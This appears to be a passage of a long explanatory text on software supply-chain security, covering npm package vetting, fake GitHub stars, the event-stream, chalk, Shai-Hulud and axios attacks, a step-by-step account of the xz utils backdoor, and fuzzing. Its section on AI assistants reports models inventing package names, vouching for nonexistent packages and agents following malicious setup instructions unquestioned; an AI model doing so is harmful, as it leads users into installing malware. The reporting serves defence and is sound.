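JavaScript developers usually get packages from npm, the largest registry, which held more than 3 million packages by September 2024, according to He and colleagues. Anyone can open an account and publish there, and npm does not review the code beforehand. That leaves vetting to the developers who install the packages, most of whom read very little of the code.

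### Installing a calendar

Suppose the tennis club wants a weekly calendar on Courtbook's home page. The developer searches npm and finds weekgrid (another invented name). Its npm page shows examples, the number of weekly downloads, the date of the latest release, the licence and a link to the source code on GitHub. There the developer sees that weekgrid has 4,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to bookmark. The examples look right, so the developer types "npm install weekgrid".

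The installer downloads the newest version of weekgrid along with its direct and transitive dependencies, say 14 packages in all. When a dependency list gives a range of versions, npm normally takes the newest version in that range. For example, "^8.3.5" accepts any version from 8.3.5 up to but not including 9.0.0. If the developer's settings allow installation scripts, those scripts can read anything the developer can, including saved passwords.

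Finally, npm adds weekgrid to Courtbook's own list, again as a range, and writes the exact version of each of the 14 packages into a lockfile. Courtbook will keep those versions until somebody updates the lockfile. Weekgrid's maintainers may have a lockfile too, but He and colleagues point out that a package cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it. Courtbook may therefore get different versions from the ones weekgrid's maintainers tested.

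The developer has read one web page and perhaps skimmed another, but has not read weekgrid's code and may not know the names of the other 13 packages. Reading the code on GitHub would not have confirmed what npm distributes, because a maintainer uploads npm's copy separately.

### What developers look at

Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 developers from 11 businesses about packages they had recently chosen. They drew up a list of 26 factors from the answers and asked another 115 people how much each one mattered. These are some of the results:

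| Factor | Share who called it highly influential |
|---|---|
| maturity and stability | 62% |
| ease of use | 55% |
| documentation | 51% |
| active maintenance | 44% |
| security | 39% |
| popularity | 30% |
| how well tested it is | 11% |

The 26 factors do not include reading the package's code. The closest is size and complexity, which 16% called highly influential. Some developers left security until after they had chosen a package. One said security was important but they did not check it up front, and would probably rely on automated tools later. Another would discard a project that had been inactive for a year. One developer reported that in banking, a security team had to inspect new packages before anyone could use them.

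Wermke, Klemmer and colleagues, in *Always Contribute Back*, got similar answers from 25 developers, architects and engineers in 2022. Sixteen used popularity measures such as downloads or stars, 11 looked for a large and active community, and eight looked for a good security record. Sixteen had a company or team policy on outside code. These policies ranged from requiring approval of every package to trusting each developer's judgement, and some were mainly about licences. About half had nobody with a security background on their projects. The sample was small and recruited partly through a freelancing site, so the counts are only a rough guide to the profession.

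A package's popularity mostly measures how many other developers chose it, perhaps because it was already popular. Checking popularity makes sense if having many users means that many problems are found and fixed. *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?*, a 2024 study of AI recommendations, cites research in which JavaScript developers believed that widely chosen packages were free of vulnerabilities. Developers who believe this have little reason to check for vulnerabilities themselves.

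In *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a survey of Rust developers, 24% of 285 respondents said they always or often review the changes in a package before adding or updating it. The survey went only to people who had worked with at least five others on popular Rust packages or their dependencies, so ordinary users of packages may well review less. About half said that the reputation of a change's authors and reviewers affected how carefully they reviewed it. An earlier version of the paper (2023) also reports that some developers read only the release notes, and that people review less once they trust a package. An attacker who takes over an old and respected package benefits from that trust.

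### Six million suspicious stars

GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents StarScout, a fake-star detector that was run on 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for accounts that star one project and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that star at least ten of the same projects, with each project getting 25 or more of those stars within 30 days.

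StarScout flagged about 6 million stars as suspected fakes. Popular projects receive some fake stars without asking for them, probably because starring well-known projects helps the fake accounts look normal, so the researchers kept only projects where fake stars made up a large part of a sudden rise in stars. That left 18,617 projects. They included nearly 17% of all projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024.

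Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, but GitHub's actions support StarScout's method. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. StarScout also found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign.

Someone choosing an npm package faces less danger than these numbers suggest. Most of the deleted projects had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Only 229 of the 18,617 projects had packages in any registry, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. The stars also stopped attracting real interest within two months. The finding is more worrying for people who use stars to judge new projects with no record of use.

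### How much of an update anyone reviewed

Maintainers may review a package's changes even if users seldom read them. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) tested this for the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Its tool, Depdive, compares the registry's copy of a package with the code on GitHub and sets aside "phantom artefacts", the files or lines that exist only in the registry. It then traces every other changed line to the commit that introduced it and checks whether a second person was involved.

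Suppose that an update to weekgrid changes 100 lines, ten of them in a file that is missing from GitHub. If a second person approved changes containing 30 of the other 90 lines, the update's review coverage is 30/90, or 33%. Depdive managed to analyse 24,944 updates, about three quarters of those selected:

| Registry | Median review coverage | Updates with no review | Updates with files missing from GitHub |
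|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 48.9% | 34.7% |
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 30.0% | 34.3% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 32.9% | 1.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 31.3% | 6.0% |

Across the four registries, only 11% of updates had every change reviewed by someone other than its author. Maintainers often review outsiders' contributions but not each other's, so review coverage tends to be either very high or very low.

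The npm figure is uncertain because many JavaScript projects are written in another language, such as TypeScript, and translated before publication. Depdive could not trace the translated files, so for some packages it assessed little more than the configuration. Imtiaz and Williams looked separately at 3,947 npm updates without phantom artefacts and still found a median of 6.1%. They suspect that projects using TypeScript review more of their code, which would make both figures too low for npm as a whole. Some of the unreviewed changes, in any registry, affected only documentation or settings.

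Depdive can also overstate how much code is reviewed, because it counts a change as reviewed if one person wrote it and another merged it, even without any sign that the second person read it. About 40% of the reviewed changes qualified only through this or a similar check. The data are from 2021, and habits may have changed since.

Most phantom files have innocent explanations. Some are translated code, others are compiled programs, and a few are private files that somebody uploaded by accident. But they make it normal for the registry's copy to differ from the public source, and an attacker can exploit that.

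### Attacks through trusted packages

In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, had lost interest in it and gave publishing rights to a stranger who offered to help. By the criteria in the interviews, this made event-stream a safer choice, because somebody was actively maintaining it again. The new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, and a later version of flatmap-stream contained code that stole bitcoin from users of a wallet program called Copay. A careful user could have noticed the new maintainer and the obscure new dependency. The malicious code was in the file on npm but not in the source on GitHub. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra code but little about its purpose, because the attacker had encrypted the harmful part. The code remained on npm for more than six weeks.

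The attack on chalk and debug in September 2025 began with an e-mail that imitated a security notice from npm. The maintainer of both packages entered login details on a fake website, and the attacker published altered versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The new code redirected cryptocurrency payments made in browsers. The maintainer had a good record, so checking it would not have revealed the attack. But the new versions had no matching changes on GitHub, and each contained a long block of scrambled code, which is unusual for such small packages. Other people noticed the altered versions within hours.

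A week later a worm named Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. It ran as an installation script, searched the victim's computer for passwords and access tokens, and used any npm tokens it found to add itself to the victim's other packages, infecting more than 500 packages in all. A user could have seen the new installation script and a very large new file, but only by inspecting the package before installing it, because the script might already have run by the time the files were on disk.

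Such attacks continued in 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes one on axios, a package that many programs use to send web requests. On 31 March, attackers used a compromised npm account to publish new versions with an extra dependency, which installed a program that let them control the victim's computer remotely. As with event-stream, someone who read only the main package would have seen a new dependency listed but no harmful code. There were also attacks on PyPI, including compromised releases of LiteLLM, which many AI applications use.

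People found the malicious versions of chalk and debug much faster than they found Heartbleed or Log4Shell. They can compare a new release with the previous one, and security companies automatically scan new versions of popular packages. Scrambled code or a new installation script is also easier to spot than a missing length check, because code without the check looks ordinary.

### Scores, shared audits and publishing rules

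OpenSSF Scorecard tries to save developers some of this work by automatically rating a project's security habits, such as whether people reviewed its last 30 changes. Of the 25 people Wermke and colleagues interviewed, 17 had neither used nor heard of such tools, and the four who had heard of Scorecard had not used it. The rating also describes the project on GitHub, not the file on npm, so somebody who steals a maintainer's npm password can publish a malicious version without changing the score.

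Mozilla's cargo-vet, a tool for Rust, accepts a version of a package only if somebody the project trusts has audited that version. A project can import audits from other organisations, and a reviewer who has approved version 1.4 needs to read only the changes in 1.5. This addresses part of the free-rider problem described earlier, because other organisations can reuse one company's audit, but it does not give anyone a stronger reason to do the audit. Projects usually begin by exempting the packages they already have, and the exemptions can stay for years if nobody has time to replace them with audits.

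Another remedy is trusted publishing, which npm and PyPI both offer. Maintainers have often published with a long-lived access token, which works for anyone who copies it. With trusted publishing, the registry instead accepts releases from a particular automated process linked to the project's repository, using credentials that expire within minutes. A worm like Shai-Hulud would find fewer tokens to steal. But an attacker who takes over the maintainer's account may still be able to publish by hand, unless the project has blocked that. Event-stream's new maintainer was authorized to publish, so trusted publishing would have accepted the malicious version.

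### Updating at once or waiting

Developers can also control when they accept new code by pinning, which means naming one exact version of a package instead of a range, so that npm does not install new releases automatically. Security specialists often recommend pinning, and npm users have gradually been doing it more since about 2020.

He and colleagues tested the advice to pin dependencies by simulating how npm projects' dependencies would have changed over 12 months. For projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, which were 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample, pinning the direct dependencies increased exposure to malicious updates. This is because of how npm avoids duplicates. Suppose Courtbook pins the compression package squeeze at version 1.2.0, and a new version of tablestore needs 1.3.0 or later. If Courtbook had accepted a range, one copy of squeeze could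 have served both. With the pin, npm has to install a second copy, and it takes the newest version that fits. Courtbook then has an old copy that gets no fixes and a second copy that can still bring in a malicious update.

Pinning works better when the maintainers of packages that others depend on do it. In the simulations, pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by almost 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their whole set of pinned versions on to their users. Users would then also receive any vulnerable versions in that set until the package's maintainers updated it.

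Waiting is less drastic. A developer can tell an update tool to ignore new versions until they are, say, a week old, and hope that somebody will discover a malicious one by then. How well this works depends on the release:

| New release | Developer who updates at once | Developer who waits a week |
|---|---|---|
| repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, such as Log4Shell | gets the fix | stays exposed for another week |
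| is malicious, and people find out within hours, as with chalk and debug | may install it | avoids it |
| is malicious, and people find out after six weeks, as with event-stream | installs it | installs it too |

An exception for urgent fixes removes much of the conflict in the first row, but only if somebody labels the fix as urgent. Many fixes come out before a database lists the flaw, and a developer who waits for the label may miss them.

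Waiting also depends on other people updating sooner. Scanners can examine a new version without anyone installing it, but if everyone waits a week, a fault that appears only in use may go unnoticed until it reaches all of them on the eighth day. Many people still update immediately. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has offered waiting periods since July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues found that by the end of April 2026, 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (9%) had set one. Most of the 135 chose a single delay for all updates, usually seven days, and none gave up waiting altogether.

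Of the 75 adoptions motivated purely by security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker. Developers may be more willing to wait when a tool suggests it than when they must work out the risks themselves. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026. The attack on axios may explain some of the April adoptions, but it came too late to explain most of March's.

There is also evidence for keeping packages up to date. *YUL* (2026) cites research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. This does not prove that old packages caused the issues, because teams that neglect updates may neglect other things. YUL is a tool that blocks AI coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, from adding any version of a package but the latest. During an attack like the one on axios, the latest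 version could be malicious, and a careful agent that had picked last month's version would have to switch to the malicious one.

### When an AI assistant chooses

Developers increasingly let AI systems choose packages, and these systems sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which names the systems tend to invent, register one, and wait for someone to install it. This is known as slopsquatting. The main early study, by Spracklen and colleagues in 2025, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. It found 205,474 different invented names. Invented names made up 19.7% of all recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026).

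Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the answers against the live registries:

| Models | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| commercial models in the 2025 study | 5.2% on average |
| open models in the 2025 study | 21.7% on average |
| five models tested in April 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |

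The best commercial model in the earlier study already had a hallucination rate of 3.6%, so most of the improvement is among open models. Small open models still often invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and found that they invented about 25% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%.

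In Churilov's test, the model that invented packages most often did so in 3.4% of its answers. If answers were independent, a developer who asked it 20 such questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one invented name. Usually the installer would report an error, because only about 1% of the invented names acquired a real package within six months. Names on a list that had accidentally become public were registered no more often than unpublished ones, so attackers did not seem to be using the list. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one answer in 3,000 that leads to a newly registered package, and many of those packages will be harmless. This estimate assumes that attackers do not favour the names models invent most often, although they have good reason to. The five models had 104 invented names in common. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware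 before the registries removed it, and somebody registered another with malware after the test.

The models do much worse when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a nonexistent npm package as real when asked for help with it. One gave an installation command, examples and a security tip. Another model, asked about a different nonexistent package, attributed it to Microsoft, which would discourage most people from checking.

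Packages that do exist can also be poor choices. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When AI agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. But for 37% of those choices, the fix required moving to a new major version, which may require changes to the program, compared with 13% for people.

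The agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This comparison does not show how an agent and a person would do on the same task, because the two groups may have had quite different jobs. People changed almost ten dependencies per contribution and agents fewer than two, so some of the human work was probably routine updating of many packages at once.

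*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents also tend to follow a project's written installation steps without questioning the names, sources or versions of packages. Yet the same models recognise an attack when asked to look for one, much as human reviewers found far more planted flaws when told to think about security. The study recommends a short security instruction and an automatic check of names, sources and versions before anything runs, and reports that these close most of the gap. A malicious release of a real package is harder to stop this way because it has the right name and comes from the right registry, so the check may pass it until somebody reports that version.

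## The xz utils backdoor, hidden between the source code and the release

In March 2024 a database developer found a backdoor, a hidden way past a program's security, in xz utils, a free package for compressing files. It would have let its makers run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Most of it was in the public source code, but the part that activated it was only in the release files that Linux distributions download. The event-stream attack had also relied on a published file that differed from the public source. But xz utils is part of most Linux systems, and the person who published the malicious releases had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust.

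### From first patch to maintainer

Lasse Collin and others designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and by 2021 Collin was maintaining the package alone and unpaid. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructs what happened next from public messages and code changes. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a patch that added a small settings file for text editors. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin began accepting them in early 2022.

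That April, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting. In May a Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping and might get a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested handing over one of the two versions. On 29 June 2022 Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the public code directly.

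In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified Jia Tan's contributions line by line. Most were documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. Jia Tan also set up the project's new home on GitHub, answered users' questions and announced releases. In March 2023 Jia Tan became the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Each of these jobs saved Collin work, and most gave Jia Tan more control. Jia Tan's involvement lasted until 28 March 2024. Przymus and Durieux put its length at 2.6 years, although their dates are only 2.4 years apart.

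Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. After the attack, Collin reviewed all of Jia Tan's changes again and published notes on the website of Tukaani, the group that hosts xz. Many entries read only "OK". Others describe a memory leak and similar errors that he had corrected soon afterwards, or additions that he disliked but accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting. So Collin had been reviewing this work, and he saw a productive contributor who made ordinary mistakes.

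### Who was behind the accounts

The messages and code changes are public, and there is little doubt about which account published the backdoor. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan created and signed the malicious release files. It is unlikely that someone else had taken over Jia Tan's computer, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the problems that the backdoor caused.

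The evidence about the other accounts is circumstantial. Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably invented, partly because the journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the e-mail addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen data. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published by the security company Kaspersky, adds that the addresses follow a similar pattern and the messages contain similar language mistakes. But Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts. Impatient complaints are common in open source, so the messages to Collin prove little on their own.

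The case against a fourth account, Hans Jansen, is stronger. In June 2023 it contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later needed. It then disappeared until March 2024, when it asked Debian to adopt the second malicious version. Two unfamiliar accounts wrote in support within about a day. After a Debian contributor objected to how the update was being made, one of those accounts replied, "can this just be fixed?" Debian updated the package on 27 March.

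Securelist offers three explanations. A small team may have run the whole operation, or one person may have used several names. Or Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom others recruited or manipulated in early 2024, and Kumar and Ens may really have been annoyed users. The malicious changes came at hours when Jia Tan had not usually worked, perhaps because somebody else was using the account or because Jia Tan was in a hurry. Others looked for clues in the time zones recorded with the changes, but Collin warns that these have mundane explanations, such as one developer recording a change in another's name with permission.

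In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) thought the attack's sophistication suggested that a government was behind it. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that nothing yet showed whether the attacker was a state, a hacking group or a single developer. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) reports that the attacker was still unidentified in July 2026.

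### A payload in the source and a trigger in the release

The backdoor's compiled payload was hidden in two files for testing whether xz could decompress data correctly. Compression projects commonly include such files, and some are damaged on purpose to check that the program handles them correctly. They are not readable text, and according to a note written long before Jia Tan arrived, many had no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer who opened one would have expected to see meaningless data.

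The trigger relied on another ordinary practice. Before xz can be built, a script called configure has to examine the computer and choose suitable settings. Developers usually generate this script and its supporting files only when they prepare a release, so a release artefact normally contains files that are missing from the public source. Jia Tan altered one of these supporting files. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) follows what it did during a build:

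1. It searched the source folder for a particular pattern, which appeared only in a test file labelled as corrupt.
2. It swapped tabs with spaces and underscores with dashes throughout that file, which repaired the damage, and then decompressed the result with xz itself.
3. This produced a short script, which extracted a longer one from the other test file.
4. The longer script checked that the build was for Linux on a common type of processor, used the expected tools and was making a package for Debian or for a system in the Red Hat family.
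5. If so, it added the compiled payload to liblzma, xz's library of compression functions.

Anyone who built xz in the usual way from the public source got a clean library. Freund (2024) disclosed the attack in the message *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Freund suggests that the check for package builds was meant to hinder investigators, who would probably build the program by hand.

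The backdoor targeted the Secure Shell service (SSH), which administrators use to log in to remote computers. Most Linux systems use a version called OpenSSH. When its server program starts, Linux loads the libraries it needs and fills in a table with the addresses of their functions. It then locks the table so that nobody can change the addresses later. Hans Jansen's speed improvement made liblzma choose the fastest version of a calculation by running some of its own code before Linux locked the table. The backdoor used that moment to replace the address of a function that checks login keys with the address of its own code.

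The substitute examined the key offered by each visitor. If the key contained a command signed with the attackers' private key, the server ran the command before completing the login. Otherwise, the normal check went ahead. A stranger who discovered an infected server could not have used the backdoor, and ordinary users could still have logged in.

### Why a login service loaded a compression library

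OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but several distributions had added a patch that made it load the library. Linux systems commonly start their services with a program called systemd, which tracks when each service is ready. According to a message on Openwall's mailing list (2024), the patch came from Debian and fixed a problem in which systemd could lose track of a running SSH server. The patch used systemd's library, libsystemd, to notify systemd that the server was ready. That library could also read compressed log files, so it loaded liblzma. A message on Fedora's mailing list calls the patch "innocuous-looking".

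| Who | What they could see | Why the path did not stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Collin, for xz | every change to the public source | the trigger was only in release files that Jia Tan made, and xz's code had no obvious connection with SSH |
| packagers at Debian and Fedora | the release files and the patch to OpenSSH | extra build files are normal, and the person packaging OpenSSH need not know who maintains xz |
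| OpenSSH's developers | their own code, which used neither library | distributions added libsystemd afterwards |
| systemd's developers | that libsystemd loaded liblzma | they needed it for logs, and other people decided which services used libsystemd |

Anyone could see which libraries the SSH server loaded, because a standard command lists them. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, it printed 28 lines, according to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Solar Designer, 2024). Solar Designer, a security specialist, had recognised the general risk half a year earlier and changed the SSH package for another distribution, Rocky Linux, so that libsystemd did not stay in the server's memory. That change would probably have stopped this backdoor from working. The other distributions carried on as before, since knowing that SSH loaded too many libraries did not tell anyone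 that one of them was malicious.

A Red Hat employee offered OpenSSH's developers the notification code in 2016 (jjelen (2016), in *Add systemd notify code to to track running server*). Two years later they too received a warning, when Peter Stuge wrote on their mailing list that depending on libsystemd was undesirable for security. The OpenSSH developer Damien Miller replied that the underlying problem seemed to be mostly bad assumptions in systemd (Miller (2018), in *openssh 7.6 and 7.7 on Oracle Linux 7*). OpenSSH left the code out, which kept its own version free of liblzma. The distributions still had the reliability problem, so they kept their patch.

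Debian's packager, cjwatson (2024), explained the decision in *A backdoor in xz* on the day of the disclosure, writing that it was hard to make SSH work properly with systemd without a patch, and that OpenSSH would never accept one. Other readers pointed out that the notification is a short piece of text, which OpenSSH could send with five to ten lines of code and no library. Miller proposed such a version that same day, and OpenSSH soon accepted it. OpenSSH's *Call for testing* lists it among the changes in version 9.8. Posting as djm (2024) in *nit*, Miller said OpenSSH would have done this sooner if systemd had published a specification. Several readers disputed that, and one said the documentation went back to 2010.

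On 29 February 2024, five days after the first malicious release, a contributor to systemd proposed that libsystemd should load liblzma only when a program needed to decompress something. The project accepted the change on 5 March. One purpose was to shrink the files that Linux needs at start-up. Once distributions had adopted the change, the SSH server would no longer have loaded the backdoor.

### Half a second on an idle machine

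Jia Tan published the first malicious version, 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024. Within days it was in Debian's unstable edition, which developers use for testing. On 4 March, testers of Red Hat's distributions began seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan made a public change that supposedly fixed the errors, then replaced the two test files, saying that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. The new files contained the real fix. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March.

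Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release. He was measuring a very small difference in PostgreSQL's speed and needed an otherwise idle computer, but the SSH server kept using the processor for about half a second at a time. Automated scanners were trying to log in and failing, as they do on almost any public server, and handling those failed logins should have taken very little work. Popular accounts, including Mastronardi's, say that the discovery began when Freund noticed a slow login, which he calls a myth in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024).

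A diagnostic tool traced the time to liblzma but could not identify the functions involved. Freund then remembered a Valgrind warning that had appeared in PostgreSQL's automated tests in late February. He had looked into it but had been unable to make sense of the disguised build code, and had suppressed the warning.

Freund could tell from the login delay whether the backdoor was active, because a failed login took 0.807 seconds with it installed and 0.299 seconds without it. It stayed inactive when he started the server by hand in the normal way, and sometimes vanished when he rebuilt the library. He first suspected that the problem came from Debian, because the public xz source produced a clean program. Then he found the altered file in xz's own release. He alerted Debian and a private list for distributions, and disclosed the backdoor publicly the next day.

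The malicious versions had mainly reached test editions of Linux distributions, including Fedora 40 beta, and there is no evidence that anyone used the backdoor. Debian returned to an older version within a day. Collin published clean releases two months later.

### Many eyes or luck

Freund's discovery resembles what Raymond described in his formal version of the many-eyes claim. Freund, a user with no role in xz or OpenSSH, noticed a symptom, traced it through other people's code and brought in specialists. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect it. Hundreds of people took part in the project's discussions afterwards. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, think similar attacks are possible on closed software, and regard how quickly outside experts could investigate this one as a major strength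 of open source.

The xz case gives much less support to the popular version of the claim, that people find flaws by reading. Nobody who read only the public source could have found the trigger, so their chance of success in the model of independent readers was close to zero. Even sabotage in plain text went unnoticed. In late February Jia Tan had put a stray full stop into a build file, which made the build treat Landlock, a Linux security feature, as unavailable. The full stop stayed there until people began searching for malicious code.

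Raymond's model also assumes that the core developers want to fix the problems that users report. Several people noticed symptoms of the backdoor, but Jia Tan answered them with a believable explanation and a new version, which satisfied users who had no reason to suspect the maintainer. Freund avoided being falsely reassured because he kept investigating and reported to the distributions instead of to xz.

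Freund stresses the role of luck. Posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences." He happened to need a quiet machine, had turned off a processor feature that would have made the bursts shorter, and remembered the earlier warning. In the podcast, he doubted he would have succeeded on the second attempt if the first had not made him suspicious.

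The attackers' mistakes also helped expose the backdoor. Freund thinks they may have rushed because they knew libsystemd was about to stop loading liblzma, and that with more time they might have made the backdoor fast enough to escape his attention. If so, the developers trimming libsystemd contributed to the discovery without knowing about the backdoor. Cox mentions the same theory, which only the attackers could confirm.

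Somebody else might have found the backdoor later, since far more people would have run it once it reached the main editions, but perhaps only after an attack. Schneier believes that similar operations have succeeded before, given how lucky this discovery was. His worry is reasonable, but we can't infer from one case how many others there are. There could be about nine undiscovered backdoors for each public one if people catch a tenth of them, or one for every nine if they catch nine-tenths. Freund is more optimistic. He says that people have caught other attempts earlier, and that perhaps only ten projects would give an attacker access to so many machines through SSH.

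### Reproducible builds and the public repository

After the attack, many people recommended reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and instructions gets the same program, byte for byte. Outsiders can then rebuild a distribution's package and compare their copy with the distribution's. If somebody has tampered with the distribution's build machine, the two copies will differ.

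Reproducible builds would not have revealed the xz backdoor because, as Lins and colleagues point out, they do not help when the source file they start from is already compromised. Everybody who rebuilt version 5.6.1 from Jia Tan's release artefact in the same way would have got the same backdoored library, and comparing the builds would have shown no difference.

Building from the public repository, where developers keep the source and its history, would have avoided the backdoor. The malicious test files were there too, but nothing would have extracted the payload from them. GitHub's page for each release offered both the files that Jia Tan had uploaded and an archive that GitHub had generated from the repository, which would also have been safe to build.

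| Method | Result for xz | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| reproducible build from the release artefact | the same backdoored library every time | tampering during the distribution's build | malicious code already in the release artefact |
| building from the public repository | a library without the backdoor | anything a maintainer adds only to the release | malicious code in the repository |
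| recreating the release artefact from the repository and comparing the two | a mismatch in the altered file | anything a maintainer adds only to the release | malicious code in the repository |

Distributions have had reasons to prefer uploaded files. These contain the prepared configure script and usually carry the developer's digital signature, which GitHub's automatic archives lack. But a signature proves only who made a file, and the backdoored files carried Jia Tan's genuine signature.

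In April 2024, Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on most. Only ten used the archive generated automatically from the repository. For nine, the researchers could not establish where the code came from. The rest, about two thirds, used separately uploaded files or another channel. Some projects had no public repository at all, and the maintainer of the mail server Postfix had said he would never want to share code before releasing it.

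That count was preliminary, made only two weeks after the disclosure, before most of the response. A few distributions had reacted quickly. Arch Linux began building xz from its repository on the day Freund raised the alarm, even though it had not patched OpenSSH and so was not exposed to the SSH attack. Haiku, a small operating system, switched to GitHub's archives two days later. Debian's tools already let packagers work directly from a project's repository, so the main obstacles there were probably habit and the work of converting thousands of packages.

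If every distribution made that change, a malicious maintainer would have to put the trigger in the repository, where others could read it and its history would be preserved. This would help, but the stray full stop suggests it would not always be enough. Lins and colleagues also recommend that projects store the commands that generate their test files instead of the finished files, so that reviewers can read what each file is supposed to contain.

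### Fake helpers after Jia Tan

Neither kind of build prevents an attacker from becoming a maintainer. Debian requires new maintainers to meet existing ones and show proof of identity, which would make it harder to use an invented identity. But Lins and colleagues note that attackers can steal identities or bribe somebody to lend one, and that people who write privacy software may be in danger if they have to reveal their names. Freund advises maintainers to treat pressure to give up control as a serious warning sign.

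In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported a series of similar e-mails sent under different names. They urged the foundation to fix unspecified vulnerabilities in a popular project and to make the sender or senders its new maintainers, despite their having done little for it before. According to the foundation's warning, which Solar Designer passed on, nobody had given them access, and two projects outside the foundation had seen something similar.

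Jia Tan's approach took years, but much of the work was translation, spelling corrections and small fixes. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make such work take much less effort. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that a contributor cannot earn trust by running the tool.

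## Fuzzing and AI bug-finding in place of human readers

Many packages have only one or two people reading their changes, but a computer can test code continuously. Fuzzing does this by running the code on generated inputs, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service has offered it free to open-source projects since 2016. More recently, AI systems that read source code have found vulnerabilities in packages that people had reviewed and tested for decades. These systems now find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can fix them.

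### How a fuzzer works its way into a program

Purely random input rarely gets far. Suppose that squeeze, Courtbook's compression package, accepts a file only if it starts with four particular bytes, which it checks one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guessed all four at once would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs far fewer because it tracks which parts of the program each input reaches:

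1. It runs the program on a sample input and records the branches taken, meaning the points where the code can go one way or another.
2. It changes the input at random, for example by altering a byte or repeating a section, and runs the program again.
3. If the changed input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes. If not, it usually throws the input away.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can repeat the crash.

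An input with the right first byte reaches the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it and no longer has to guess that byte. If the fuzzer always knew which byte to vary next, it would need 256 attempts per byte, or 1,024 for all four. Real fuzzers don't know this and need more attempts, but still thousands rather than billions.

*Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)* (Wheeler, 2015) describes afl, a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski that counts how often the program under test takes each branch. Afl generated valid JPEG images from a starting file that contained only the word "hello".

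### What counts as a failure

A fuzzer can try so many inputs because nobody has to work out the correct result for each one. It therefore needs some other sign of a bug, usually a crash, and Heartbleed did not cause one.

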